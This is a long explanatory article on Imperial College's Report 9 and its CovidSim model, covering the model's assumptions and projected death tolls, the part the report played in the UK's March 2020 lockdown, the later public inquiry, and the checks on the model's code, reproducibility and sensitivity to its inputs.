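# Imperial College's Report 9 and how much weight one model should carry in policy

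## What Report 9 modelled and what it concluded

Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London released Report 9, a simulation study of the COVID-19 epidemic, on 16 March 2020. It was the ninth in a series of papers the team had been posting online since January. In the report, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nothing was done to slow the virus. They argued that only a long and severe cut in social contact would keep hospitals within their limits. One week later the UK was in lockdown. The timing made the report famous, and many people remember it as a single model driving a national decision. Even a critic of its assumptions counted it among the influential simulations behind UK policy (*The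 coronavirus response*, 2020).

On the day of release the world had 164,837 confirmed cases and 6,470 deaths. Great Britain had reported about 20 deaths by 14 March, though the true number could have been much higher because testing was patchy. There was no vaccine, and the Imperial team expected none for at least 12 to 18 months. The government took its scientific advice from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). A SAGE subgroup, SPI-M-O, brought together modelling teams from several universities to compare results. Ferguson sat on both groups. Two weeks before Report 9, SPI-M-O had already told SAGE in its *Consensus statement on 2019 novel coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020) that the virus was probably spreading in the UK in a sustained way.

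### The basic quantities

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people one case infects. R0 is its value at the start of an epidemic, before anyone has immunity and before any countermeasures. Case numbers grow when R is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1. If countermeasures block a fraction p of transmission, then R = R0 × (1 − p), and R reaches 1 when p = 1 − 1/R0. Report 9's central estimate of R0 was 2.4, which means countermeasures would have to block 58% of transmission to bring R down to 1. That threshold would be 50% if R0 were 2.0 and 62% if it were 2.6.

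Immunity can also stop an epidemic from growing. Once roughly 58% of people have caught the virus and recovered, each new case infects only one other person on average, and the epidemic peaks. Infections continue after the peak because many people are still infectious. In a population that mixes completely at random, the final share infected, z, solves the equation z = 1 − e^(−R0·z), which gives 88% at R0 = 2.4. The Imperial simulation gave 81%. One would expect a somewhat lower figure when people keep meeting the same relatives and classmates.

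Report 9 compared two strategies that use non-pharmaceutical interventions, which are measures other than drugs or vaccines that reduce transmission. Mitigation slows the epidemic but leaves R above 1, so the epidemic peaks lower and ends through immunity. Suppression brings R below 1 and keeps it there, so case numbers fall and most people never catch the virus. The population therefore builds up very little immunity, and the epidemic can return whenever the measures lapse.

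The value of either strategy depends on the infection fatality ratio, the share of all infected people, with or without symptoms, who die. Ferguson (2023) pointed out in *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, written for the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic, that a ratio of 0.1% would have implied "only" 50,000 deaths and made mitigation much more workable.

### How CovidSim works

The program behind the report, now called CovidSim, is an individual-based model, meaning that it tracks each simulated person separately. Ferguson's group first built it to study pandemic influenza. According to the comparative review *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic*, the original 2005 version was one of three models that informed the US federal plan for an influenza pandemic. The main addition in early 2020 was detailed modelling of who would need a hospital bed and for how long.

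At the start of a run, the program builds an artificial population whose households and workplaces statistically match those of Great Britain. It divides a map of Great Britain into cells one kilometre square and fills them with people according to population density, using census data for ages and household sizes. It then creates schools, universities and workplaces of realistic sizes and assigns people to them, using commuting data to determine how far workers travel.

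Next the program introduces infections, starting in early January 2020 and doubling every five days. The team scaled this seeding so simulated deaths matched the real count up to 14 March. An infectious person can then pass the virus to others at home, at school or work, or through random encounters in the community, which are more likely between people who live near each other. The team set the contact rates so that each of these three settings accounts for about a third of transmission. They had little COVID-19 data for this, so they drew on data from influenza and surveys of who meets whom.

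In Report 9's model, symptoms appear an average of 5.1 days after infection, though some people never develop them. Infected people become infectious half a day before that point, and those with symptoms are 50% more infectious than those without. Infectiousness also varies so much between individuals that a few people cause a large share of new cases. The generation time, the average gap between a person's infection and the infections they cause, is 6.5 days. Together with R0 values from 2.0 to 2.6, this produces an epidemic that doubles every five days at the lowest R0 and every 3.8 days at the highest. People who recover are immune for the rest of the simulation.

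The last stage turns infections into hospital patients and deaths. In the British population, 4.4% of infected people need hospital care, 30% of those need critical care, and half of the critical care patients die, so 0.66% of all infected people die in critical care. The team set deaths among other patients so that the overall infection fatality ratio was 0.9%. The ratio rises steeply with age, from 0.002% in children under ten to 0.15% in people in their forties and 9.3% in those over 80.

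The 0.9% was the hardest of these numbers to estimate, because nobody knew how many mild infections Chinese testing had missed. Ferguson describes estimating this from twelve flights that took foreign nationals home from Wuhan between 29 January and 8 February. Health authorities tested everyone on board, whether or not they felt ill. The results implied that around 1% of Wuhan's population was carrying the virus at the peak. Assuming people test positive for about 14 days, official counts had caught only one infection in 19. Scaling down the 18% death rate among reported cases by that factor gave a first estimate of 0.8 to 0.9%. Further data lowered it to 0.7% for China, and adjusting for Britain's older population raised it to 0.9%, with a 95% interval from 0.4% to 1.4%.

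Until 14 March, two days before publication, the team assumed that 15% of hospital patients would need intensive care. They then doubled the figure to 30% because of reports from Italy and conversations with NHS colleagues.

### The five measures

Ferguson and colleagues modelled five interventions, alone and in combination. Each one changes the contact rates of particular people in particular places. Most have the drawback that people who stay away from work or school have more contact with their families.

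| Measure | Assumed effect on contacts | Assumed compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Case isolation | People with symptoms stay home for 7 days; contacts outside the household fall 75% | 70% |
| Household quarantine | The whole household stays home for 14 days; community contacts fall 75%, household contacts double | 50% |
| Distancing of over-70s | Workplace contacts fall 50%, other outside contacts 75%; household contacts rise 25% | 75% |
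| Distancing of everyone | Community contacts fall 75%, workplace contacts 25%; household contacts rise 25% | All households |
| School and university closure | All schools and three quarters of universities close; contacts rise 50% in students' households and 25% in the community | Not applicable |

These percentages are mostly judgements. In a 25 February paper for SAGE, the team had warned that it had no reliable estimates of the effect of any measure except school closure, even for influenza, and that it had picked plausible values instead.

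No single measure is enough for suppression, as a rough calculation for general distancing shows. About a third of transmission happens in the community, so a 75% cut there reduces total transmission by 25 percentage points. Extra contact at home adds back about eight points, and the 25% cut at work removes at most another eight. General distancing alone therefore blocks perhaps a fifth or a quarter of transmission, while suppression requires blocking 58%.

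Report 9 did not model a full lockdown. It mentions one only in passing, as a step that would go beyond its strictest package by also stopping people from going to work.

### Doing nothing, and slowing the epidemic down

With no measures and no change in behaviour, the simulated epidemic peaks after about three months and infects 81% of the population. The death toll is roughly the number of people infected multiplied by the 0.9% of them who die. *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases, deaths, and demand* (Davies, Kucharski and colleagues, 2020), which studied the same question with a separate model at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, used a UK population of 66.4 million. With that population, the calculation is 66.4 million × 0.81 × 0.009, or about 484,000 deaths, roughly 5% below the published 510,000. Rounding in the 0.9% and the uneven spread of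 infection across ages could easily account for the difference.

So the famous number depends very little on the simulation's detail. Ferguson agrees, saying that every epidemic model in use at SPI-M-O would have predicted infection of 80% or more of the population at an R0 of 2.5 or higher, and that a simpler model his team used later that month gave almost identical results for the UK. CovidSim added a way to represent measures such as household quarantine directly, because it simulates individual households.

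Uncertainty in the infection fatality ratio affects the projected deaths more than uncertainty in R0 does. Raising R0 from 2.0 to 2.6 increases the projection from 410,000 to 550,000. Deaths are proportional to the infection fatality ratio, so the team's interval of 0.4% to 1.4% gives totals from about 230,000 to about 790,000. The report gives the interval for the ratio but no corresponding range for its estimate of 510,000 deaths.

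Report 9 projected that patients would fill all critical care beds by the second week of April. Demand would then peak at about 180,000 beds, compared with a surge capacity (the most the health service could provide in an emergency) of about 5,000.

Mitigation improved on this, but only to a limited extent. An epidemic that stopped exactly at the herd immunity threshold, when 58% of people had been infected, would still kill around 350,000. Three months of case isolation and household quarantine gave almost the same result, with 349,000 deaths at R0 = 2.4. To do much better without suppressing the virus, a policy has to change who gets infected, so the best mitigation package added four months of distancing for the over-70s. It roughly halved deaths, to about 250,000, and cut peak demand for critical care by two thirds.

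That still left demand at least eight times surge capacity. The eightfold figure is based on the more optimistic of the critical care assumptions the team examined. The report's appendix shows a peak of about 60,000 beds for the same package, twelve times the 5,000 available.

Stricter temporary measures could lead to more deaths. With measures starting at the earliest trigger tested, replacing distancing of the over-70s with distancing of everyone raised projected deaths from 258,000 to 443,000. Three months of strong suppression leaves most people without immunity, so the epidemic returns at close to full size once the measures end. Imperial's modellers had raised this risk with SAGE eleven days earlier in *Timing and Triggering of NPIs* (MRC Centre for Global Infectious Disease Analysis, 2020). Temporary school closure alone prevented only about 2% of deaths in the model.

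### Suppression, switched on and off

A five-month suppression policy had the same problem. If measures ended in September, infections rose again and caused a large epidemic later in the year, and the more effective the suppression had been, the larger that second epidemic was. Report 9 therefore simulated two years of policy in which some measures were switched on and off. Case isolation and, where the package included it, household quarantine stayed in force throughout. General distancing and school closure began when the weekly number of new COVID-19 cases in intensive care across Great Britain passed a threshold, and stopped when it fell to a quarter of that threshold. The thresholds tested ranged from 60 to 400 cases a week.

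At R0 = 2.4 the three suppression packages gave these results, with each range covering the different triggers:

| Package | Deaths over two years | Peak critical care beds | Share of time with distancing in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation, quarantine, general distancing | 85,000–98,000 | 9,700–11,000 | 68–87% |
| Isolation, general distancing, school closure | 12,000–53,000 | 1,200–5,700 | 81–89% |
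| All four measures | 8,700–39,000 | 1,200–4,900 | 71–78% |

Across all the values of R0 that the team tried, total deaths under suppression range about twentyfold, from 5,600 (R0 of 2.0, all four measures, the lowest trigger) to 120,000 (R0 of 2.6, schools open, a trigger of 200 or more). Each total depends on the R0, the package of measures and the trigger, so anyone who quotes a single Report 9 figure for deaths under suppression has, knowingly or not, chosen all three.

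With all four measures at R0 = 2.4, raising the trigger for action from 60 to 400 weekly intensive care cases more than quadrupled modelled deaths. Infections take two to three weeks to show up in hospital figures, so many more people are already infected by the time cases reach the trigger. Report 9 recommended that Great Britain act before intensive care admissions passed 200 a week.

Ferguson and colleagues concluded that distancing would have to be in force at least two thirds of the time until a vaccine arrived, which they thought could take 18 months or more. The breaks from distancing were short partly because so few people had been infected. At a fatality ratio of 0.9%, 39,000 deaths correspond to a little over four million infections, or about 7% of the population. Nearly everyone is still susceptible after two years, so each relaxation lets infections rise again.

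### What "viable" meant, and what the team left out

The team's best-known conclusion from these results was that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time". *Second Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2023) explains that "viable" meant meeting the government's goal, by then explicit, of not overwhelming the NHS. It adds that UK pandemic planning before 2020 had never included keeping demand within NHS capacity, and that the assumption, sometimes unstated, was that hospitals would resort to extreme triage. The same tables could have supported a different recommendation if the goal had been different.

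Report 9 says it does not consider the ethical or economic implications of either mitigation or suppression, beyond noting that suppression carried "enormous social and economic costs" which might themselves damage health. It does not estimate lost income, lost schooling, or illness that went untreated because of the measures, and it does not subtract these harms from the benefits of suppression.

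The 510,000 figure has two further omissions. It leaves out the additional deaths that would follow once hospitals could no longer treat everyone, which makes it too low for the scenario it describes. It also leaves out spontaneous changes in behaviour, which would have lowered the number of deaths. The team thought it "highly likely" that people would change their habits even without government orders, and called the absence of any such change unlikely in the sentence that introduces the unmitigated results. Ferguson later said they omitted these changes because nobody had a validated quantitative model of how people respond to an epidemic. He defended the scenario as the standard baseline against which modellers measure the benefit of acting.

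A baseline like this is a "what if" scenario. According to *Chapter 5*, the modelling chapter of an independent report on the UK government's website (updated in 2023), people often mistake such scenarios for predictions, which they cannot be, because they depend on policies and behaviour that nobody knows in advance.

Report 9 acknowledged broad uncertainty about how the virus spread, how well each measure would work, and how far people would reduce their own risks. But the team found that the ranking of the mitigation policies held for any R0 between 2.0 and 2.6 and any infection fatality ratio between 0.25% and 1%. They were much less sure of suppression, their preferred strategy. They wrote that no society had ever kept up such disruptive measures for so long, and that it was "not at all certain that suppression will succeed long term".

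## What part the report played in the lockdown decision

In the popular account of March 2020, the British government meant to let the virus spread slowly, then reversed course within days of the Imperial team publishing a frightening forecast. Cowley (2020) wrote in *Neil Ferguson*, a New Statesman profile, that many people believe the report "panicked the government". Ferguson partly supported this account when he talked to Cowley in July 2020. He said the projected 500,000 deaths were "never really going to happen", and that "the numbers which really changed policy" were those showing that anything short of a lockdown would still mean 250,000 deaths and an unsustainable load on the NHS.

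Reuters journalists Grey and MacAskill named Imperial as one of two modelling centres that had "mostly driven government policy". In 2021 two House of Commons committees criticised the "slow and gradualist approach" that scientific advisers had proposed and the government had adopted. If ministers adopted that approach because their advisers proposed it, a change in the advice plausibly led them to abandon it.

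But the popular account fits the dates poorly, because most of Report 9's information about deaths had been available to government advisers for at least two weeks.

### What advisers knew by early March

Imperial had its first estimate of the infection fatality ratio by 10 February. According to Ferguson, some participants in SAGE and SPI-M-O doubted it and questioned whether it was wise to rely on a single group. SAGE did not accept a ratio of 1% for planning until late February. That ratio implied over half a million deaths in an unchecked epidemic. Grey and MacAskill report that on 2 March the government's modelling committee warned of more than 500,000 deaths.

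The next day SAGE considered projections of hospital demand and deaths under mitigation from two teams. The teams, at Imperial and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM), had worked independently and reached similar results. According to a summary paper for that meeting, demand for beds in the worst case would "still greatly exceed supply" whatever the measures achieved.

The government kept its strategy anyway, and Ferguson thinks this was partly because of how the 1% fatality rate was labelled. SAGE had adopted it as part of a "reasonable worst case", a planning scenario that officials treat as unlikely almost by definition. The minutes of 3 March record SAGE's advice that the true infection and fatality rates would probably be lower, but Ferguson considered 1% a likely value.

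On 25 February SAGE saw CovidSim runs that included packages of measures strong enough to bring R below 1. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, responded that this could delay the epidemic until autumn or winter, when the NHS is under most pressure. For the next two weeks SAGE therefore asked modellers for ways to flatten the peak without causing a second one, rather than for ways to stop the epidemic.

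The program used for Report 9 had produced suppression scenarios three weeks earlier, and policy did not change. This weakens the claim that one model caused the lockdown, since something else must have changed by the middle of March.

### The week before publication

At SAGE on 10 March, Ferguson asked the officials from Number 10 whether they knew what 4,000 to 6,000 deaths a day would feel like. He felt they were treating the projections as something that would not happen. Later that day he emailed one of those officials, Ben Warner, that the current plan had a rational basis if the Prime Minister and Cabinet understood and accepted the likely toll. He warned that mass distancing and shutdowns "could be worse than the disease". He thought the worst outcome would be to start on mitigation and then abandon it during a national crisis because politicians found the deaths unacceptable.

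Six days before Report 9, its lead author was pressing the government to face the numbers, but not pressing for a lockdown. He told Cowley that he most regretted having been too equivocal at SAGE in those weeks.

Steven Riley, a colleague of Ferguson's at Imperial, argued for suppression in a paper that SPI-M-O discussed on 11 March. He argued that mitigation would fail to achieve its own aims, because people would cut their contacts once hospitals were overwhelmed, and the epidemic would then last up to 18 months instead of ending quickly. He estimated between 400,000 and 1.7 million deaths, assuming that the fatality ratio would rise four- or fivefold when patients could not get treatment. Ferguson thought that history did not support the prediction of a longer epidemic and that the extra mortality was hard to defend in detail. Riley's argument still started a wider email debate among SPI-M-O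 members about whether suppression was feasible.

Ferguson describes the SAGE meeting of Friday 13 March as pivotal, and at times heated. When he asked NHS England's representatives whether the health service could cope with any of the mitigation scenarios, even with surge capacity, they answered "No". He had heard NHS staff indicate this informally, but never on the record at SAGE. John Edmunds of LSHTM also brought a paper on repeated lockdowns and tried to have it discussed. Yet the minutes record SAGE as "unanimous" that complete suppression would cause a second peak, a point the UK's public inquiry later put to Ferguson.

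Ministers heard the argument over the weekend of 14 and 15 March. Dominic Cummings, then Boris Johnson's chief adviser, later told MPs that he and colleagues had used a whiteboard in Downing Street to set out why the existing plan would overwhelm the NHS, and had put this to Johnson on 14 March. The same day, officials asked Imperial for slides comparing hospital demand under mitigation and suppression, for Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser. Ferguson believes senior ministers saw the slides at a meeting on the morning of 15 March. He also emailed Whitty and Vallance that day about how strict measures would have to be to keep intensive care within surge capacity, using results that would appear in Report 9.

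On 16 March Imperial shared the report with the government and presented it to SAGE, which now advised bringing in tougher measures quickly. Imperial made the report public at 5pm. The government announced its voluntary distancing measures the same day.

### How much of the shift to credit to Report 9

Ferguson played down the report's role in his later evidence to the inquiry. He said its aim was "primarily pedagogical", to explain the difference between mitigation and suppression. He accepted that its line about the "only viable strategy" proposed a policy, but felt that in the UK it reflected a decision made the day before.

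That defends the publication better than it defends the modelling. If ministers turned towards suppression on 15 March, they may have done so with Imperial's slides in front of them, and the analysis behind those slides was largely the same as in Report 9. His remark to Cowley about the numbers that changed policy is compatible with this, since the mitigation results could reach ministers without the published paper. He is also an imperfect witness to what moved ministers, because he had no meetings with them during the pandemic and never met Johnson. His advice reached the Prime Minister through Whitty and Vallance.

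Most plausibly, Imperial's work had a large influence on the shift of 13 to 16 March, alongside the NHS's "No", and its publication added public pressure to a change already under way. The work could have this influence only because the government's goal had changed or become explicit. Once ministers would not accept overwhelmed hospitals, projections they had had since early March ruled out mitigation. Ferguson thinks SAGE might have reached its conclusion a little faster if ministers had stated that limit at the outset. He adds that nobody had formally compared the consequences of overreacting with those of reacting too little.

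The team's work may have reached the government more directly in France. Ferguson told Cowley that in early March he had shown results to a colleague at the Institut Pasteur, who took them straight to President Macron. Ferguson understood that they were one of three pieces of evidence behind the French lockdown.

### The hospital data and the final week

The government took another week to move from voluntary distancing to a legal lockdown, and Report 9 explains less of that decision. The report's strictest package stopped short of a lockdown, and Ferguson says that package was closer to what Johnson announced between 16 and 20 March than to the measures of 23 March. On 18 March the government announced that English schools would close to most pupils. Nearly every other European country had already closed its schools.

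Advisers learned that week how far the epidemic had already advanced. Until early March the UK had mainly tested travellers and their contacts. A dataset that modellers received on 11 March listed 16 hospital patients whose infections had no link to travel. Even if cases doubled every three days, that number would have grown to only about 160 by 21 March. NHS returns for that day showed 2,156. Ferguson concludes that the earlier data had missed more than 90% of hospital cases, and that the epidemic was about two weeks further along than those data suggested.

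Imperial received the first of the new NHS returns on 16 March, the day it published Report 9, so the report underestimated how far the epidemic had advanced. By 22 March, weekly intensive care admissions had passed 400, the highest trigger the report tested.

On 20 March Ferguson sent Vallance an assessment, based on the NHS returns, that London's hospitals would exceed surge capacity within two weeks at the current rate of growth. SPI-M-O agreed, and SAGE adopted the conclusion on 23 March, at a meeting where Imperial presented no new work. Ferguson believes these findings were pivotal in that evening's announcement, though he was not present when ministers decided. A projection from recent hospital admissions needs a growth rate and a count of beds, but not simulated households.

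### One model or several

Researchers at other universities have complained that Imperial had too much influence. Thomas House of Manchester called it "overwhelmingly dominant", and Leon Danon of Exeter said that Imperial and LSHTM together dominated SPI-M-O's early work. Ferguson replied that no other country had involved so many modelling groups and that Imperial was never SAGE's only source.

Ferguson also concedes much of Danon's point. Groups at Edinburgh and Cambridge contributed to SAGE's discussion of timing on 5 March, but Ferguson says Imperial and LSHTM had the only well-developed COVID-19 transmission models that SPI-M-O was then using to study interventions. He acknowledges that neither he nor Edmunds was independent of the work they presented to SAGE, which came from their own teams.

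LSHTM used a compartmental model, which tracks the numbers of people in groups such as susceptible, infected and recovered, whereas CovidSim follows individuals. Because the two models were built differently, their agreement is decent evidence that the result did not come from a quirk of CovidSim.

The agreement between Imperial's and LSHTM's results is weaker evidence about the inputs. On 1 March, modellers from both teams met NHS leaders and other experts at Imperial to agree planning figures, and the group adopted Imperial's estimates of how fatality varied with age. Any error in a shared number would have affected both teams' results. LSHTM did make one independent check, using the outbreak on the Diamond Princess cruise ship to estimate a fatality ratio of 0.5%, a little over half of Imperial's figure for Britain.

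LSHTM's lower infection fatality ratio would have greatly reduced Report 9's projected deaths, but it would not have made mitigation workable. Scaled down to that ratio, the report's best mitigation package still needs more than four times the available critical care beds, instead of at least eight times. Ferguson says the conclusion would have held at a ratio of 0.3% or lower. The finding that ruled out mitigation therefore depended much less on the fatality ratio than the projected death tolls did.

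Waiting for agreement between groups also delayed planning. Ferguson reckons that three weeks passed between Imperial's first fatality estimate and a proposal to plan on 1%, and that final sign-off took another week. He calls the delay "clearly regrettable in retrospect", though he understands the caution given how uncertain the estimate was. In February, at least, the advisory system erred more by hesitating to rely on one group than by relying on one too readily.

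### What the public inquiry found

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by Baroness Hallett, published its findings on political decision-making on 20 November 2025. She summed up the response as "too little, too late" in the Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*. The Inquiry rejected the criticism that governments were wrong to lock down on 23 March, but found that earlier measures might have made a lockdown unnecessary, according to the key findings reprinted in NEN's *COVID verdict*. On this view, the government's mistake was failing to act in the weeks before Report 9, when milder measures could still have worked.

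Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, concluded that SAGE had worked well, had given high-quality advice under intense pressure, and needed no fundamental change. The weaknesses she identified included how it recruited participants and how government commissioned its advice. According to the Inquiry's summary, which East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reprinted, SAGE had no systematic process for securing a broad enough range of expertise. It found people through existing networks and depended on who could take time away from their normal jobs.

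Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, told the Inquiry that its links with SAGE's behavioural science group were "non-existent initially". Report 9 left out spontaneous changes in behaviour, while Riley's paper made them central. The behavioural scientists were best placed to judge between these choices, but they had no regular contact with the modellers making them.

Ferguson denies that SAGE suffered from groupthink, though he can see how its minutes gave that impression, since they emphasised consensus over disagreement. In evidence reported by the BBC, Vallance conceded that the scientists had been "wrong" to think they could apply restrictions precisely enough to produce a manageable wave over the summer. Advisers at Imperial, LSHTM and elsewhere had all spent weeks modelling versions of that plan, so having more teams does not by itself bring more challenge if they are all working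 on the same question.

### The dispute over 23,000 deaths

The Inquiry's most quoted number also came from Imperial modelling. In its executive summary, the Inquiry said that "modelling has established" that a mandatory lockdown on or immediately after 16 March would have cut deaths in England up to 1 July by 48%, or about 23,000.

Infections were doubling about every four days, which multiplies them by roughly 3.4 in a week, so locking down a week earlier might have averted 70% of the deaths in that wave. Ferguson told MPs in June 2020 that deaths might have been halved, an estimate he calls deliberately conservative. A later Imperial study by Knock and colleagues fitted a model to the English epidemic and found that locking down on 16 March would have reduced deaths by 48%. Ferguson's statement applies this figure to deaths up to the end of November. He says the reduction was not larger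 because the autumn wave would have grown slightly faster if fewer people had been infected in the spring. That could explain a figure for deaths to the end of November, but not the study's 48%, which covers deaths only to 1 July.

Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two Oxford academics who have long criticised the case for lockdown, objected to the Inquiry's reasoning from the day it reported. In *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published* (2025), they wrote that the Inquiry "fails to question faulty assumptions" and does not adequately consider alternative explanations. In February 2026 they challenged the 23,000 estimate in a post that GB News covered in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*.

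The writer Mark Honigsbaum defends the Inquiry in *Lockdown Redux*, arguing that judging the reliability of epidemic models was never in Hallett's remit and would have suited a body such as the Royal Society better. He adds that she took statements from Heneghan and from Sunetra Gupta, another critic, on the assumptions in Ferguson's model and on why they thought Britain had enough immunity by March 2020 to do without a lockdown. The point about remit is fair, but it also means that the Inquiry's use of the 48% is not an independent check of it. Later evidence went against the immunity argument. By July 2020, antibody surveys suggested that about 7% of people in England had caught the virus, according to Cowley, far below the roughly 58% needed for herd immunity at Report 9's central R0, and a large second wave followed in the autumn.

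Ed Humpherson, head of the UK's statistics watchdog, the Office for Statistics Regulation, raised a more damaging problem on 19 February 2026. In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, he wrote that "established" and "would have been reduced" overstated the certainty of the result. He had also confirmed with Ferguson that the model's hypothetical scenario moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier, but the Inquiry had credited the whole saving to the mandatory lockdown.

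In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, accepted that "established" was too definitive and said the Inquiry had tightened its checks on statistics in its summaries. He pointed out that the main report used the more careful "estimated" and "could have", and that the academic paper had not made the scenario clear. He stood by the finding that lockdown should have come a week earlier, saying it rested on all the evidence.

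Humpherson's correction also matters for a separate objection from the statistician Simon Wood. Wood worked backwards from daily deaths, using the typical delay between infection and death, and argued that infections were already falling before 23 March. If he is right, voluntary measures and people's own caution had brought R below 1 without a legal order.

Hospital figures narrow the disagreement over when infections peaked but don't settle it. Ferguson counts 2,836 newly diagnosed hospital patients in England in the week of 16 to 22 March and 9,117 in the week after. If patients were admitted nine days after infection, there were more than three times as many infections from about 14 to 20 March as in the week before. A peak just before lockdown would still fit these totals. But Ferguson says that Imperial's planning work in late March overestimated the effect of the 16 March measures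 and so predicted too early a peak in infections. He also says nobody will ever know whether a more voluntary approach could have achieved suppression in the UK.

Wood's argument weakens the 48% estimate less than it seems to, because the scenario behind the estimate also starts the voluntary measures earlier. If those measures had already made infections fall, introducing them a week earlier would still have saved many lives. In that case, though, it would be wrong to credit the legal order with the saving. The model's estimate covers all the measures together, so it cannot show how much the legal order added.

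## Criticism of the code and the assumptions, and what the checks found

In April 2020 the Imperial team published a version of CovidSim's code, and the argument about lockdown became partly about software. People on both sides treated four separate questions as one: whether the program was well written, whether someone else could run it and get the published numbers, how much its outputs changed when its inputs did, and whether the inputs were right. The answers can differ, because badly written code can still calculate correctly, and even a well-written program will give a wrong death toll if the fatality ratio entered is wrong.

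### The quality of the code

When Report 9 came out, CovidSim was a single file of about 15,000 lines of C. Microsoft and the code-hosting company GitHub then helped the team break up and reorganise the code. According to Ferguson, Imperial released the reorganised code with tests that catch accidental changes in its output, and soon added the settings and scripts for reproducing Report 9. Imperial did not release the version that had produced the report.

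In a passage reprinted in *So the real scandal is*, a May 2020 post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, the journalist John Fund complained that the model ran on undocumented, 13-year-old influenza code, that Ferguson had declined to release the original, and that the public had waited six weeks for a heavily revised version. The complaint about delay is fair, since the UK was in lockdown before outside programmers could inspect the code. Ferguson notes that independent review of model code is uncommon and rarely forms part of peer review. Imperial's practice was therefore normal for the field, but few papers in the field bear on a decision as large as a national lockdown.

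Software engineers called the code "horrible" and "a buggy mess", according to Nature's *Critiqued coronavirus simulation gets thumbs up from code-checking efforts* (2020). But John Carmack, a well-known videogame programmer who helped clean it up, said it had fared "a lot better" under code analysis tools than much modern code, in comments that Imperial printed in *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results*. He and others found bugs, but generally in parts of the program that were switched off or never reached. As a volunteer on the project, Carmack was not a neutral judge, but he had worked through the code for weeks.

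The most specific charge was about random numbers, which CovidSim uses to determine, for instance, who infects whom. A computer generates these numbers from a starting number called a seed, so two runs with the same seed should match exactly. Critics pointed out that CovidSim's runs sometimes did not, and the MP David Davis raised a seed bug in Parliament.

The critics were right that the code could give different results when rerun unchanged. Imperial College London says later runs differed slightly from the published ones partly because the code had since become deterministic. Unrepeatable results are a real defect for a programmer, because they make it hard to tell whether an edit has introduced an error. Defenders replied that the model is random by design and that modellers average over many runs, so an unrepeatable run is just another random sample. That reply holds as long as the bug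 only changes which random numbers come up and does not push the results in one direction. It fits Report 9 slightly less well, because the report used one run per result instead of an average, but chance has little effect on national totals once many thousands of people are infected.

A large error in the code would also have shown up in the projection of 510,000 deaths, which a one-line equation can approximate. Ferguson describes such comparisons as a standard way to check an epidemic model, because formally proving that the code is correct is rarely feasible. No simple equation can approximate the two-year runs in which measures switch on and off, so those results depended much more on the program working properly.

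### Whether others could get the same numbers

Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, co-founded Codecheck in 2019 to test whether the programs behind scientific papers produce the published results. In May 2020 he ran the reorganised CovidSim and summarised its output with two scripts that Ferguson supplied. His summary files were identical to the ones Ferguson had generated with the same code. The numbers differed slightly from those in Report 9, mostly by less than 5%. Imperial College London attributes the differences to the change to deterministic code, slightly different population files and averaging over ten runs.

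Eglen issued a "certificate of reproducible computation" confirming that the reorganised program gives essentially the published results. He did not review the epidemiology, as the University of Cambridge pointed out.

His check did not settle whether the clean-up had hidden problems in the original code. A group of computational scientists based mainly in Amsterdam and London later obtained the original, unreleased version and reproduced Report 9's results exactly, but only on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The code was fragile: they could not get the same results on a Linux machine, and did not investigate why because Imperial no longer supported that version.

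A team at Edinburgh also moved CovidSim onto the national supercomputer and found it reproducible. Graeme Ackland, the physicist who led the work, calls the seed bug "irrelevant" in the University of Edinburgh's *COVID‑19 Modelling & Epidemiological Analysis*. He adds that people considered the work "not independent" because his team had corresponded with Imperial.

This is a good record by the standards of the field. In *Reproducibility of COVID-era infectious disease models*, Henderson, Hickson and colleagues (2024) tried to regenerate the results of 100 randomly chosen modelling papers from January 2020 to August 2022. They fully succeeded with four and partly with eight. Among the 100 most cited papers, they fully reproduced 11 and partly reproduced 22. The usual obstacle was missing code, as only 19 of the random papers and 48 of the most cited linked to any. Report 9 would also have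 failed this test on 16 March 2020, because its code was not available then.

### How far the outputs move when the inputs change

In 2021, the Amsterdam and London group published the largest test of CovidSim's sensitivity to its inputs. The program has 940 input parameters, many of them irrelevant to COVID-19. With advice from Imperial, the group picked 60 to explore and narrowed these to the 19 that mattered most. It gave each one a plausible range instead of a single value, then ran the model 3,000 times for each of two scenarios, both of which used all four of Report 9's suppression measures.

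Report 9 projected 8,700 deaths over two years for one scenario, with an R0 of 2.4 and the lowest trigger for action, 60 intensive care cases a week. The average across the new runs was almost double that, and the worst combinations of inputs gave five or six times as many. In the other scenario, with an R0 of 2.6 and a trigger of 400, Report 9's figure was also near the low end of the range. In relative terms, the outputs varied about three times as much as the inputs in the first scenario and twice as much in the second.

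Critics could reasonably say that Report 9's suppression figures looked far more precise than they were. But epidemics themselves amplify small differences, so threefold amplification does not point to a fault in the software. Suppose one set of assumptions gives an R of 0.9 and another gives 1.1. After ten generations of infection, or about 65 days, weekly cases have fallen to 35% of their starting level in the first case and grown to 260% in the second. A difference of about 20% in R has produced a sevenfold difference in cases. Any model of suppression operates close to R = 1, the threshold between decline and growth. The unmitigated total varies less, because an unchecked epidemic stops only when it runs out of people to infect.

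Three inputs explained half the variation in deaths in the first scenario and two thirds in the second. They were the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the delay before people with symptoms isolate, and how much distancing reduces contacts in the community. Imperial had set the last by judgement. Ferguson says that with more time the team would have tested a wider range of values for the effectiveness of distancing and household quarantine. CovidSim was slow to run, so they varied R0 and the triggers instead.

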